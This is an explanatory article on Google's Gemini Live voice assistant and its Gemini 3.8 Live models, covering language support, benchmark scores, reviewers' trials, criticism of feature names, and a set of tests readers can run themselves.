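Google's Live API guide lists 99 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, although Gemini 3.6 made more than twice as many errors in Yoruba as in Swahili. The live models may perform differently, but Google does not publish their error rates by language. Firebase, whose examples use an older live model, lists only 24 languages or combinations for the same API, including a combination of Indian English and Hindi.

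Google Cloud labels each of Transcribe's 86 language entries "supported" or "experimental", depending on how ready it is. About a third are supported, including four varieties of English. Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Egyptian Arabic are experimental. Latin American Spanish is too, although the Spanish of Spain and the United States is supported. The figure of "over 85 languages" counts both groups, so someone in Mexico could find Spanish on the list and still be using a version that Google considers unfinished.

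A list of languages also doesn't show how well combinations of them work. Ninety-nine languages form 4,851 pairs, and Gupta and colleagues tested five, all including English and counting Canadian French separately. Neither of the studies that tested Gemini includes results for speech that mixes Catalan with Arabic, for example.

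## What did Gemini 3.8 Live bring in September 2026?

On 15 September 2026, Google released two models for live spoken conversation, Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking. Gemini Live therefore got a new model three weeks after TechRadar's report, though not one called 3.5 Live. The main advance is that the assistant can keep talking while it works on a hard request or waits for outside software. The scores Google published with the release mostly measure reasoning and task completion. They give little information about interruptions, live visuals or mixed languages, the three abilities in the August reports.

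### Who got which model

*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) called the two models Google's most advanced live dialogue models yet. The standard model is for businesses that run many conversations and want to keep costs down. Extended Thinking is for complex requests that need several steps of reasoning, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 3.8 Live与Extended Thinking实时对话模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the announcement.

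| Who | Model | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Google's apps | Extended Thinking | Gemini Live, Gmail and Keep |
| Developers | Both | Gemini API and Google AI Studio |
| Businesses | 3.8 Live | Early access in Gemini Enterprise, with Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience to follow |

The first row comes from Li, who reported that Extended Thinking powers the three apps. So Google gave ordinary users the model for harder problems rather than the cheaper one. This fits the features it had added to Gemini Live in August, because requests like sorting an inbox or planning a week of dinners involve several steps.

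Developers could start using the new models on the day of the release. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) introduced both to developers, along with the transcription model from August. Tech Dev Notes logged a new guide to thinking in the Live API at 18:02 UTC, about an hour after Google's announcement. Developers can also use the models through other companies' voice toolkits, such as LiveKit and Pipecat.

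3.8 Live was generally available in the Gemini API by 21 October, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026). General availability usually means a company considers a product ready for commercial use. Google had offered 3.1 Flash Live to developers as a preview, which usually comes with fewer guarantees.

Google adds an inaudible watermark called SynthID to all speech its AI models generate. Software can look for the watermark to identify a recording as AI-generated.

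### How Extended Thinking avoids a long silence

Some models can reason before they answer, by producing intermediate text that the user doesn't hear. This "thinking" makes answers more accurate but takes time. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported how large the trade-off was for the previous model, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis on a set of audio questions called Big Bench Audio:

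| Thinking setting of 3.1 Flash Live | Correct answers | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 70.5% | 0.96 seconds |
| High | 95.9% | 2.98 seconds |

The high setting gained 25 percentage points but added two seconds to every reply. A user who hears nothing for three seconds may think the assistant missed the question and repeat it.

Extended Thinking can reason and speak at the same time. If a user asks, "My flight lands in Boston at six on Friday. Can I still make Anna's dinner?", the model can immediately say "Let me check that" and start working in the background. It might use function calling to find the dinner in the calendar and then look up the driving time. If this takes a while, it can tell the user what it has found so far, such as the dinner's 7:30 start time. It gives the answer when it finishes.

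The app also needs to detect whether the model is still working. In an ordinary reply, the model has usually finished when it stops speaking, but with Extended Thinking it may say "Let me check that" and go quiet with most of the work still to do. The Live API therefore reports an interaction status of "in progress" or "idle", according to Tech Dev Notes. An app could use this status to show that the assistant is busy or to avoid ending the session too early.

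These opening phrases, or fillers, do not make the answer arrive sooner. If Extended Thinking had the same response times as 3.1 Flash Live, it could start the filler after about one second, finish it after two and begin the answer after three. The user would hear two gaps of about a second each instead of one of three seconds, which is probably more comfortable.

Fillers also make delays harder to compare. A test that stops the clock at the first sound would record one second in this example, although the user waited three for the answer. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, which timed the useful part of each answer for the older Gemini models, would be a fairer test.

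Reports differ on whether the standard model also uses fillers. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, described them as a feature of both models, but 凤凰网 mentioned them only for Extended Thinking. Google's developer guide covers them along with that model's background reasoning. They are therefore probably specific to Extended Thinking.

It is less clear what happens if the user speaks while the model is working. Many people would answer "Let me check that" with "okay, thanks". In the Live API, an interruption cancels pending function calls, so if the server treated "okay, thanks" as an interruption, it could cancel the search the user was waiting for. Google warns developers about a similar problem with a robotics model that processes live video. According to Tech Dev Notes, messages sent to that model on a fixed timer can interrupt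 its reasoning. Nobody appears to have tested whether saying "okay, thanks" interrupts Extended Thinking.

### The August claims against the September release

When Google described Gemini 3.5 Live to journalists in August, it promised four improvements. The table compares them with what Google announced for the 3.8 models.

| Ability | August promise for 3.5 Live | September claim for the 3.8 models | Google's documentation | Scores published with the release |
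|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | Copes better with mid-sentence interruptions | Natural, fluent conversation | Apparently the same rules as before | No separate score |
| Live visuals | Processes them better | Takes in visuals in near real time | At most one picture a second | None |
| Languages | Recognises them better | Detects and switches between 97 | Model chooses the reply language | None |
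| Background tools | Uses tools during a conversation | Keeps talking while tools run | Asynchronous function calling by default | Task completion only |

The evidence is strongest for background tools, which run while the conversation continues. Google says the model can use them, and its documentation describes the mechanism, which 3.1 Flash Live lacked. Digital Matters gives the example of a telephone helpline that looks up a caller's membership record during the call. The caller could explain the problem in the meantime.

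The evidence that Gemini 3.8 Live handles interruptions better is much weaker. Summaries of the September announcement mention more fluent conversation but no specific improvement to interruptions. Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, reported that the assistant keeps the context of a conversation when interrupted. But Blake credited this to the programming interface, and 3.1 Flash Live also kept a record of the conversation after an interruption. The new model may still be better at telling a real interruption from an "mm-hm", since a model can improve without any change to the documented rules.

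"Near real time" is a modest claim about visuals, since it is consistent with the existing limit of one picture a second. Google does not seem to have published a score for how well either 3.8 model understands a live camera view.

The language claim is mostly not new. Google had already cited more than 90 languages for 3.1 Flash Live and promised automatic switching for Gemini 2.5. Wheatley reported that the new models can change language mid-conversation, which is easier than following a sentence that mixes two languages. Google may have made the models more accurate in these languages without adding many more, but the published scores do not measure this.

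### What the main voice benchmarks measure

Google used three benchmarks to present 3.1 Flash Live in March. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how each one works and who ran it.

Audio MultiChallenge, run by the data company Scale AI, tests long spoken conversations. The model has to follow instructions, use what the user said earlier, avoid contradicting itself and cope when speakers correct themselves. For example, a user might ask for all prices in euros, talk about something else for several turns, and then say, "Find me a room for Tuesday, no, Wednesday." A good reply would offer rooms for Wednesday with prices in euros. Wu and Ding wrote that 3.1 Flash Live led with 36.1%, which means it failed nearly two thirds of the time.

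ComplexFuncBench Audio tests whether a model can make a series of function calls for a travel booking, where later calls depend on earlier results. For example, the model might need to find a flight before it can search for a hotel near the right airport, then use the hotel's address to book a taxi. The original test used written requests, so Google turned them into synthetic speech and ran the test itself.

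Big Bench Audio has 1,000 recordings, each with a single question. Google describes it as a test of understanding speech, sounds and accents. But thinking raised 3.1 Flash Live's score from 70.5% to 95.9%, so many of the questions probably require reasoning as well.

| Benchmark | Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio MultiChallenge | Minimal | 13.9% | 26.8% |
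| Audio MultiChallenge | High | 21.5% | 36.1% |
| Big Bench Audio | Minimal | 69% | 70.5% |
| Big Bench Audio | High | 90.7% | 95.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | High | 71.5% | 90.8% |

The thinking settings are those of 3.1 Flash Live, and Google presumably ran the older model with comparable ones. The best-known scores, 36.1% and 90.8%, both come from the high setting. Developers got the minimal setting by default, and Google has not disclosed which one it used in the Gemini app. At the minimal setting, 3.1 Flash Live was hardly better than its predecessor on Big Bench Audio but scored almost twice as high on Audio MultiChallenge, so it was better at long conversations even with minimal thinking.

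The 90.8% score for function calling is less impressive than it looks. Wu and Ding compared it only with Google's previous model, so it doesn't show that Google leads other companies. The test also used synthetic voices, which don't hesitate or start again unless somebody scripts it. In Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, which used recordings of real people hesitating and starting again, the same model completed 54% of the requests. The tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that hesitant speech accounts for some of it.

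Google emphasised other tests for the September models. Neither Wheatley nor 凤凰网 reported a score for 3.8 Live or Extended Thinking on Audio MultiChallenge or ComplexFuncBench Audio, so there is no direct way to tell whether the new models follow instructions better over a long, messy conversation.

### How the 3.8 models rank against their rivals

Extended Thinking ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Speech to Speech Index. Blake reported that it scored 82.6 points, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra at 81.5. Wheatley reported that it also beat Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. Blake's summary gives 82.6 as the score for both Google models, but the article itself and the other two reports give it only for Extended Thinking. The standard model's score may well be lower.

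| Test | Gemini model | Result | Rival result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to Speech Index | Extended Thinking | 82.6, first place | 81.5, GPT-Live-1 Astra |
| Big Bench Audio | Extended Thinking | 97.7% | 97.0%, Step-Audio R1.1 Realtime (March) |
| τ-Voice | Extended Thinking | 68.6% | None |
| τ-Voice-banking | Extended Thinking | 35.1% | None |
| Speech Agent Arena | 3.8 Live | Second place | None |

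Extended Thinking got about 23 of the 1,000 Big Bench Audio questions wrong, compared with 30 for Step-Audio and 41 for 3.1 Flash Live at its high setting. The seven-question difference between Extended Thinking and Step-Audio could easily be chance. Scores are also close to the maximum, so the test can no longer separate the best models very well.

τ-Voice is harder and more like ordinary use. The Gemini 2.5 live model completed only 45% of its shopping tasks even with clear, polite callers, so a result of 68.6% for Extended Thinking is probably a real improvement. It is difficult to say how large, because the older figure covers only shopping, and neither report gives the conditions under which the new model took the test.

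Extended Thinking completed only 35.1% of the tasks in the banking version. A bank could hardly let an agent with that success rate handle calls unsupervised, even though the model was near the top of the general rankings.

The standard model came second in the Speech Agent Arena, which 凤凰网 cites as a sign of its popularity with users. Such a ranking can reflect qualities that accuracy tests don't measure, such as a pleasant voice, but users may also prefer wrong answers that sound confident.

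The two reports differ on EVA-Bench, a test of voice agents from the software company ServiceNow. Wheatley reported that 3.8 Live ranked first. 凤凰网 reported that both models extended the Pareto frontier, meaning no other system beat them on both accuracy and quality of conversation. That is a weaker claim, because if one agent scored 80 for accuracy and 60 for conversation, and another scored 60 and 80, both would be on the frontier and neither would be first overall.

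### What the scores leave out

None of these results measures how long users wait for an answer. Neither report gives a response time for the 97.7% on Big Bench Audio, and 3.1 Flash Live needed three times as long to reach its best score. Blake mentions response cycles of less than 500 milliseconds. If that figure is correct, it must either exclude the Live API's default wait of roughly 800 milliseconds at the end of a turn or be based on different settings.

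The scores also do not measure false cut-offs. Tests that use one recorded question at a time, such as Big Bench Audio, cannot detect them. τ-Voice can, but Google's published result is for completed tasks, which could include those where the agent repeatedly interrupted the customer.

In *InteractionBench*, 3.1 Flash Live spoke during 54% of mid-sentence pauses. Repeating that test with Extended Thinking would show whether users can now pause to think without being interrupted. The test would need to count fillers such as "Let me check that" as interruptions when the user was about to continue.

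### Later live models

Google announced one addition, Live Avatar, nine days after the release. Chang and Zheng (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*, describe it as giving Gemini's conversational AI a visual presence in near real time. Live Avatar affects what the user sees of the assistant, so it is separate from Gemini Live's ability to interpret a camera view. The version number stayed at 3.8, which suggests that Google added the feature to the September model instead of replacing that model.

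No successor to the 3.8 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's models, had Gemini 3.8 Audio as its newest entry for live conversation. That card covers 3.8 Live, Extended Thinking and two models that read text aloud. The list also includes Gemini 4 Argon, from October, so Google had moved to a new generation of general-purpose models without a matching live one. However, the list omits Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, so a very recent live model could be missing too.

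## How did reviewers judge the voice experience?

Most reviewers who tried Gemini Live found it quick and easy to talk to, but their trials give little evidence that Google improved it in August or September 2026. The most enthusiastic articles about interruptions repeat Google's own announcements. The one detailed trial from the autumn got a good result with mixed languages but apparently didn't test interruptions or the camera. A widely repeated complaint from late August was about the names of Gemini's features, not the conversation.

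### News reports that repeat Google's claims

TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things*, published on 26 August, begins with Google's description of the new model rather than a trial. Graham Barlow attributes the claim of a "major improvement" to Google and writes that the model "will be" better at handling interruptions. The headline makes Google's promise sound like a finished fix that he had tested. He could hardly have tested it in the app, because Google almost certainly did not launch the model that day.

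Barlow also calls Gemini Live one of the best things about using Gemini on a phone. His opinion deserves some weight because he is TechRadar's senior editor for AI and had tested the assistant before. But he was judging the version people already had, so his praise is not evidence that a newer model would be better.

The headline also said that Gemini Live could "finally" handle interruptions. Two years earlier, TechRadar's *Google Gemini Live is the first AI that almost encourages you to* (2024) said users could interrupt the assistant whenever they wanted. That article, too, reported on a Google announcement.

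When Google moved Gemini Live to 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026, the technology site Chrome Unboxed ran a headline much like TechRadar's, *Google just fixed the biggest issue I’ve had with Gemini Live conversations*. In the article, Humphrey (2026) wrote that the assistant could struggle when users hesitated, stuttered or tried to interrupt. Humphrey had experienced the problem, but the only evidence for the fix was Google's announcement.

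Five months later, the same site published a more favorable account of the assistant. In *Gemini Live just became a true AI agent*, Payne (2026) recalled that the original version had let users interrupt without awkward pauses. Payne was introducing Google's new productivity features and did not describe a test of interruptions either.

Some comparisons with rival assistants also rely on company material. When OpenAI released GPT-Live in 2026, Android Authority judged it more advanced than Gemini Live, partly because of how it responded in OpenAI's demonstrations. Demonstrations are weak evidence of how an assistant handles interruptions, because the company chooses which conversations to show. The site also noted that GPT-Live could hand tasks to other models, an ability Google has since added to Gemini Live with Spark.

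### What early users found

*Using Gemini Live was faster than Google, but also more awkward* (2024), The Verge's account of trying the assistant on launch day, is much more informative about interruptions than the news reports. A week earlier, the sound in the reviewer's car had failed during a road trip, and a passenger had searched Google for at least five minutes. Gemini Live suggested a working solution in about 15 seconds, but then it "kept talking".

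Later, while Gemini Live was giving ideas for entertaining a dog, the reviewer interrupted to ask about an indoor obstacle course that would not annoy the neighbours. Gemini Live produced more ideas. But a colleague, Sean Hollister, took over and interrupted it easily.

It is hard to tell why two people had different experiences with the same assistant. Hollister was more familiar with such assistants and may have spoken sooner or more firmly, which would have made his voice easier to detect. The Verge's team was also crowded into a glass booth, where echoes and other voices could have interfered with the phone's speech detection. Alternatively, the assistant may have stopped correctly for the first reviewer but then failed to act on the new request, which would be a problem with understanding rather than timing.

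Android Authority had a better experience in the same month. Its reviewer chatted with Gemini Live about video games and found it close to talking to a person. The reviewer also mentioned that the assistant had failed on stage at Google's launch event, and planned to run harder tests.

In another early trial for Android Authority, Rita El Khoury, whose third language is English, found that Gemini Live understood her natural speech. With the older Google Assistant, she had needed to plan each sentence before saying "Hey Google". Her experience is encouraging for people who speak English as a foreign language, but she did not test sentences that mix languages.

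An upgrade can be hard to notice, as Barlow found when he tested Gemini Live in February 2025. Google had emailed users to announce a new model that could understand several languages, dialects or accents in one conversation. In TechRadar's *Free Gemini Live update brings better conversation skills and understanding of accents*, Barlow reported that the conversation went smoothly but that he could not pinpoint what had changed, if anything.

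Barlow then asked Gemini Live to translate Spanish words into English. More often than not, it told him that the word was the name of a town in California or Michigan. He suspected his pronunciation was to blame, and the assistant eventually translated some of the words. Single words are also hard to recognize without a sentence for context, and many California towns have Spanish names, so a town was a plausible guess.

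Barlow inferred that he had the new model because Gemini Live gave February 2025 as the date of its last update. This is weak evidence because a language model can be wrong about its own version, so he may have been comparing the old model with itself.

### Screen sharing, noise and comparisons with ChatGPT

The most specific praise for the visual features comes from an April 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News, *Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing capabilities*. The user simonw shared a screen while reading scientific papers and asked aloud what the mathematical symbols meant. simonw had never memorised them and called this "a huge help". The task suits Gemini's live models well because a page of symbols stays still, so one picture a second is enough. But simonw used Google AI Studio, a website for developers, rather than the Gemini app.

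In June, Snyder (2026), in *I barely use Gemini's default chatbot after trying the new Gemini Live*, found Gemini Live "finally useful for everyday queries". The review covered the May redesign, which changed what users see on the screen during a conversation, so it is not evidence of how well the assistant understands a camera view.

Tom's Guide's *I challenged Gemini Live vs ChatGPT in 5 voice challenges* includes an accidental test of interruptions. When the reviewer put the phone down, ChatGPT broke off and asked what else it could help with. It could not continue when asked, so the reviewer had to repeat the question. ChatGPT still won that round because its answer was more thorough. Gemini Live did well when asked for a funny sales pitch for a maple pecan latte, partly because it talked less. An assistant may therefore win such a contest overall because its answers are better, even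 if it is worse at taking turns.

In November 2025, Android Authority found ChatGPT's voice mode significantly better than Gemini Live, and criticised Google for charging $10 a month to use Gemini Live on smart speakers. After a later trial, an Android Authority reviewer called Gemini Live "amazing to try on a speaker" and liked being able to start a conversation by voice, without taking out a phone. The two opinions are compatible, since Gemini Live can be easy to start on a speaker and still be worse than ChatGPT's voice mode.

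### Trials from September 2026 onwards

Few people seem to have published a detailed trial of Gemini Live since Google changed its model on 15 September. The most useful account comes from Android Police, which Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026) quoted at length ten days after the change. The timing suggests that the reviewer used Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, but the quoted passages don't name the model or the phone.

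The reviewer found the assistant fast. It spoke faster when the reviewer did, and it kept up when the reviewer changed languages, even several times within one sentence. This is the best hands-on evidence for any of the three abilities in the August reports, and it goes further than Android Authority's test of Hindi-to-English translation earlier in September. However, the reviewer does not say how many sentences they tried or which languages they used, and some language pairs are much harder than others.

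The reviewer was most impressed when Gemini Live recognised "T-O-P-G-3-3-K" as "Top Geek" with a 3 in place of a reversed E. The reviewer spelled the name out one character at a time, though, which makes it easier to follow than a code such as Gupta and colleagues' "host-2854" spoken in the middle of a bilingual sentence.

Android Police was still disappointed. Its reviewer wrote that such conversations feel, at best, like a call to technical support, and that Gemini Live never seemed like another human being. Two years earlier, Android Authority had found a slower, less capable version close to human. The assistant is unlikely to have become less humanlike since then, so the reviewers probably had different expectations. A general impression of how human an assistant feels is therefore a poor way to compare two versions.

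In *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice*, published by Engadget in late September, Wankhede (2026) wrote that both assistants now spoke more naturally. This may make conversations more pleasant, but an assistant that speaks naturally can still interrupt its user.

A November poll was much less favourable to Gemini as a whole. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. Excluding the 5.6% who did not use Gemini, the share was just under 65%.

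The poll is weak evidence about Gemini Live. Android Authority asked about Gemini in general, and people annoyed with a product are more likely to vote on whether it has got worse. The site also ran the poll after reporting complaints from Reddit that Gemini was getting "dumber", which could have influenced the answers. The poll does show that many of the site's readers were unhappy with Gemini, even while Google's models were scoring higher on voice benchmarks.

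### The complaint about product names

何's summary for SunMedia repeated TechRadar's claims about the new model. It also relayed a complaint from unnamed "foreign media" that Gemini has so many named features, such as Spark and Daily Brief, that users may have to work out which one they need before they can ask for help. ETtoday's *Gemini功能太多出現反效果？* (2026) made the same complaint on the same day, and its headline attributed the complaint to users.

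The original is almost certainly an opinion article from the technology site TechCrunch. *Gemini від Google має проблеми з брендингом* (Сизов, 2026) appears to be a Ukrainian translation of it, with a TechCrunch photograph and links to three earlier TechCrunch articles. The translation contains the main arguments of both Taiwanese reports, often with the same examples. The Ukrainian and Taiwanese articles therefore probably represent one writer's opinion, not three independent complaints or a survey of users.

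According to the Ukrainian text, chat, Spark and Daily Brief each have their own icon and place in the Gemini app. The writer considers Spark one of the app's most useful parts but sees no reason for users to know its name. The writer thinks they should be able to type a request and let Gemini decide whether it needs an agent. The text criticizes ChatGPT, which separates "Chat" from "Work", and Anthropic's Claude for the same reason. It gives Apple more credit for improving Siri, photo and search features that people already use.

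The writer criticized Daily Brief's content as well as its name. The feature mixed urgent information with unwanted suggestions, including reminders of old Google searches. Someone who once looked up college scholarships or animal rescue may not want an AI to bring it up again. Such suggestions could be more annoying in Gemini Live than on a screen, because a listener has to interrupt the assistant or wait for it to finish, while a reader can skip a useless item at a glance.

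The article ends with a remark by Justine Moore, a partner at the investment firm a16z, that people want an assistant they can text like a friend. SunMedia quoted it right after describing Gemini's confusing menus, which makes it look like a comment on Gemini. In the Ukrainian text, the remark supports a general point about assistants that work through text messages.

In the announcement that prompted the TechCrunch article, Google promised that Gemini Live users would not have to guess whether a task needed Spark, Daily Brief or a quick search of their inbox. The TechCrunch writer agreed with the aim but argued that the app's design undermined it.

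Both can be right, because users can describe what they want in a spoken conversation and leave the choice to Gemini, but the names matter again when something does not work. A user without a subscription who asks for a week's meal plan may have to learn what Spark is, and which plan includes it, to understand why Gemini cannot prepare the document. Google's promise also depends on the assistant choosing correctly, and none of these articles tested whether it does.

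Others had similar complaints. In early 2025, TechRadar's *You only need to see this screenshot once* criticised the long list of options in the Gemini app and urged Google to simplify it, as OpenAI had promised to do with ChatGPT. In September, Singh's *Here's how I'd fix Google's AI branding if I were CEO* (2026) objected that Google was naming every new AI feature and releasing more every couple of weeks.

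*Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported in October that Google was combining Spark with the main Gemini chat, which removed part of the problem. This is close to the change requested in the August article, although Google may have planned it before that article appeared.

### A test that readers can run

Anyone with the Gemini app can test the three abilities. Google's *Latest Updates for Gemini Live on Pixel* suggests sharing the camera or screen to learn a skill or generate ideas, but answers to such open-ended requests are hard to score. The tasks below have clear right and wrong results.

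| Ability | What to do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping for an interruption | Ask for the planets in order, with two sentences on each. During Mars, say "Skip to Saturn" | Stops within about a second and continues with Saturn |
| Ignoring short feedback | Ask the same question, but say "mm-hm" during Mars | Carries on |
| Waiting through a pause | Say "What is the capital of", pause for a second and a half, then say "Australia?" | Stays silent until the question is complete |
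| Noticing a visual change | Show the camera a key, a coin and a pen for ten seconds without naming them. Take one away and ask which is missing | Names the missing object |
| Remembering a picture | Show a handwritten four-digit number and ask only about the colour of the ink. Put it away and ask for the number ten minutes later | Gives the number or admits that it can't remember |
| Following mixed languages | Ask for a reminder in a sentence that mixes two languages you speak | Gets the task, person and time right |

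Repeating each task about ten times with different details helps, but small differences in the score still mean little. An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time would score nine or ten out of ten in about 38% of such tests, and seven or less in about 32%. So a rise from seven to nine after an update could easily be luck.

The interruption tasks are worth repeating with headphones. If the assistant does well with headphones but badly through the loudspeaker, the cause is probably echo, which a new model might not fix. After an interruption, the user can also ask which planet Gemini mentioned last. If it names one the user never heard, its record of the conversation is wrong.

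In the memory test, nobody should say the number aloud, because the assistant could then answer from the speech instead of the picture. The camera should stay on during the wait so that new pictures keep filling the context window. Repeating the test with new numbers after two, five and twenty minutes would show roughly how long the assistant can use what it saw. A made-up number is safer than a bank card, because Google said in early 2025 that it stored audio, video and shared screens in users' Gemini activity history if they had that setting turned on.

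A test of mixed-language requests can start with the same request made entirely in each language. If Gemini gets the all-Spanish version wrong, mixing in English is not the cause. The reminder Gemini creates is a better guide to what it understood than the transcript, because a different model may have written the transcript.

Users need a record of how the older version of Gemini Live behaved to compare it with a newer one. Barlow did not have such a record in 2025. Users can record their questions once, play them from a second device before and after an update, and keep recordings of the answers. Google says it releases updates to Gemini Live gradually, so a phone may still have the old version on the day an update is announced.
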